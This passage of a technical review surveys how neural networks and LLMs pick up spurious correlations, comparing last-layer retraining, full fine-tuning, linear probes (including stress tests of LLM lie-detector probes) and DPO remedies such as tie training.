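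A linear layer can sometimes separate the parts of a mixed feature. If one feature is bird + background and another is background, subtracting the second from the first leaves the bird. *Identifying and Disentangling Spurious Features in Pretrained Image Representations* (2023) supports this for pretrained image networks. It finds that dropping individual features does not remove the spurious information, but a linear layer can predict both the label and the spurious feature well. It proposes a linear transformation that splits the features into a part for the label, a part for the spurious feature and a remainder.

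With other mixtures, no linear layer can classify every group correctly. For example, if the bird and the background are each coded as ±1 and the network computes only their product and the background, multiplying these two features gives the bird exactly. But a weighted sum of them always gets at least one of the four groups wrong, so worst-group accuracy is zero. A small nonlinear model would solve this, though its objective would not be convex. It could not make up for a feature like the mixed ones in the skin images if no other feature described the lesion, because such a feature carries no information about the lesion when a patch is present.

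It is unclear how often networks mix features in this way. *Complexity Matters* (2024) finds largely separate groups of neurons for core and spurious features, and reports that last-layer retraining works by giving the spurious neurons less weight. *Out of Spuriousity* (Le and Schlötterer, 2024) looks beyond the last layer. Its method, PRUSC, removes parts of a trained network to leave a smaller one that relies less on spurious features. PRUSC needs no group labels, because ERM training already sorts the examples into clusters that reflect the spurious correlations. It did better than the other methods without group labels and about as well as those with them. This suggests that a trained network can contain useful information even when its last layer is not the best place to intervene. However, high accuracy does not prove that the smaller network ignores spurious features entirely.

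### Updating the whole network

If the frozen features are inadequate, an alternative is to fine-tune every layer. *Fine-Tuning can Distort Pretrained Features and Underperform Out-of-Distribution* (Kumar, Raghunathan and colleagues, 2022) shows how this can damage features that were already good.

Suppose the correct output is x₁ + x₂, and a pretrained network computes this sum as its only feature. In all the training examples, x₂ is zero. Training only the last layer, or head, sets its single parameter to 1, and the model is right for any x₂. Fine-tuning usually starts with an untrained head, say with a parameter of 0, and changes the head and the feature together. The gradient can change how the feature uses x₁ but not how it uses x₂, because x₂ is always zero. With very small steps, training ends with a head parameter of 0.79 and a feature of 1.27x₁ + x₂. The model fits every training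 example, but its output rises by only 0.79 when x₂ rises by 1.

One compromise is to fit the head first and then fine-tune the whole network. In this example the fitted head already gives the right answers, so fine-tuning doesn't change the feature. Kumar and colleagues compared the three approaches on ten distribution shifts, using ResNet-50s and a vision transformer with several kinds of pretraining. The table gives average accuracy.

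| Method | Data like the training set | Shifted data |
|---|---|---|
| Fine-tuning | 85.1% | 59.3% |
| Head only | 82.9% | 66.2% |
| Head first, then fine-tuning | 85.7% | 68.9% |

Fine-tuning did better than fitting only the head on the two shifted datasets that most resembled the training data, and worse on the other eight. Overfitting late in training does not seem to explain the worse results. When Kumar and colleagues stopped fine-tuning at the best point for the shifted data, its accuracy still averaged only 61.3%, compared with 67.1% for a head tuned the same way.

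The distortion measurements fit the theory less closely. On one animal dataset, fine-tuning moved the features of familiar examples by 0.0188 on average and those of shifted examples by 0.0167, a fairly small difference. Fitting the head first reduced both movements about twentyfold. The advantage of freezing also depends on good pretraining. With an older pretraining method, fine-tuning could do better on shifted data.

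Rosenfeld and colleagues found that fine-tuning made features more useful in new environments, but they refitted the classifier with labels from the target. Kumar and colleagues fitted every head to training data alone, which may explain why their results seem to conflict with this finding. Fine-tuned features may contain the necessary information even though the head trained with them uses it badly.

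Fitting the head first does not solve the problems of reweighting, either. The second step updates the whole network, so weights and constraints can lose their effect as before if training continues until the network fits every example. Kumar and colleagues did not use weights or constraints.

### Large language models

Most of this evidence comes from ResNet-50, BERT and networks of similar size. A direct test on a large language model (LLM) would be to train it on data with a known spurious feature, refit a linear layer on group-balanced held-out data, and compare its worst-group accuracy with that of an LLM trained throughout with example weights or group DRO. No study from 2025 or 2026 seems to have done this. The result would apply only to models that give a text a single score or label. When an LLM writes text, its last layer scores every possible next token (a word or part of a word),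 and each choice affects the rest of the answer.

The closest evidence comes from linear probes, which are small linear models fitted to the internal activations of a frozen LLM. A probe is effectively a second stage. In *Stress-Testing LLM Lie Detectors*, von Klinski, Lapuschkin and colleagues (2026) tested eight published probes meant to tell true statements from false ones. The LLMs were Llama 3.3 70B, Gemma 3 27B and Gemma 4 31B. The probes differed mainly in their training data.

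Three of the test sets reversed a correlation that the training data might have contained. In the first, the LLM was told to give the sum of 7 and 6 in square brackets. The true answer, "(13)", broke this instruction, and the false one, "[11]", followed it. In the second, examples in the prompt made false answers more likely than true ones, and in the third, the LLM played a character who held a false belief. Every published probe failed at least one of the three tests. A new linear probe, trained on elementary facts and on answers that conflicted with instructions, passed all three.

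A linear probe could therefore read truth from the activations, and the earlier probes had learned the wrong thing from their data. This agrees with the results on ResNet-50. But the spurious correlations were in the probes' training data, so the study does not show what happens to an LLM's features when the LLM itself is trained on data with such correlations.

Other studies suggest that a model may represent the same readable feature differently in different data. *A Robust Evaluation of Probe Robustness* (2026) finds that linear probes trained and tested on the same kind of task can predict whether an LLM's answer is correct, but that the relation between activations and correctness changes from task to task. *Investigating Linear Probe Robustness to Linguistic Register, Medical Specialty, and Corpus Shifts* (2026) reports that probes for medical questions largely still worked when the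 formality of the language changed, but failed on negated statements and even between two collections of exam questions. *Building Production-Ready Probes For Gemini* (2026) describes similar problems with long inputs and multi-turn conversations. In such cases, a head fitted to one distribution can fail on another even though the information is present.

More interpretable features have not solved the problem of generalising under distribution shift. *Are Sparse Autoencoders Useful?* (2025) tested probes on features from sparse autoencoders, which represent a model's activations using a large set of features, with only a few active at once. On eight shifted datasets, these probes often generalised worse than logistic regression on the original activations.

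Reward models, which score an LLM's answers during training, would suit a last-layer refit, since they too produce a single score. Recent work has tried other ways to correct their preference for long or flattering answers. *Debiasing Reward Models via Causally Motivated Inference-Time Intervention* (2026) finds neurons whose activations correlate strongly with five spurious features and replaces those activations with median values. This improved robustness without retraining, so at least some of the spurious information must be concentrated in identifiable neurons. Ng, Blöbaum and colleagues (2025), in *Debiasing Reward Models by Representation Learning with Guarantees*, learn new variables that exclude the spurious factors and train the reward model on those. Neither paper shows how well a balanced refit of the existing features would work.

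Most LLM training after pretraining updates more than a head. *Assessing Robustness to Spurious Correlations in Post-Training Language Models* (Shuieh, Singhal and colleagues, 2025) compared supervised fine-tuning with two methods that learn from human preferences, with a spurious feature in 10% or 90% of the training data. Performance was often, but not always, worse at 90%, and no method was best on every task. *Mitigating Spurious Correlations in LLMs via Causality-Aware Post-Training* (2025) points out that pretraining can also introduce spurious associations, so an LLM's features can already reflect them before post-training begins.

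One of the methods that Shuieh and colleagues tested, direct preference optimisation (DPO), trains an LLM on pairs of answers, one preferred and one rejected. Moya, Semendinger and colleagues (2026), in *Spurious Correlation Learning in Preference Optimization*, analyse a version with fixed features, where DPO reduces to logistic regression on the difference between the two answers' features. Suppose that there is one core feature, quality, and one spurious feature, length, scaled so that their squared differences average 1. Let μ_c and μ_s be the average differences in quality and length, and r the average product of the two differences. While the scores are small, the weight on length is proportional to

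(μ_s − r·μ_c) / (1 − r²).

Moya and colleagues conclude that DPO generally gives spurious features some weight, even with unlimited data. An important exception is when the two terms in the numerator cancel, which happens if people judge only by quality and a logistic model describes their choices. This is Shimodaira's case of a correctly specified model. But if μ_c is 0.5, r is 0.4, and a liking for long answers raises μ_s from 0.2 to 0.3, length gets about a quarter as much weight as quality. Good frozen features do not prevent this, because the preferences themselves are biased.

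Their remedy, tie training, adds pairs of answers that are equally good but differ in the spurious feature, and labels the winner at random. In this example, adding as many ties as there are ordinary pairs, with the same spread in length, reduces the weight on length from 26% to 11% of the weight on quality. *Tie training can make DPO RLHF trained AIs generalize better* summarises an experiment in which Llama-3.2-1B-Instruct had to choose between hotels after training on data where street numbers correlated with ratings. When the correlation disappeared or reversed, tie training worked much better than ordinary DPO. The theory in *Selective Tie Learning* (2026), a follow-up, also assumes fixed features.

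*Style-Debiased DPO* (2026) uses example weights instead of random labels. It labels each tie so that the answer in the less favoured style wins, and gives the tie a weight of p/(1 − p), where p is the share of ordinary pairs. If p is 60%, for example, each tie has a weight of 1.5. With these weights, the average difference in style between winners and losers is zero. The paper proves that this removes the pull towards the favoured style at the start of training. Later, the LLM's features change and it fits some pairs better than others, so the balance may not last.
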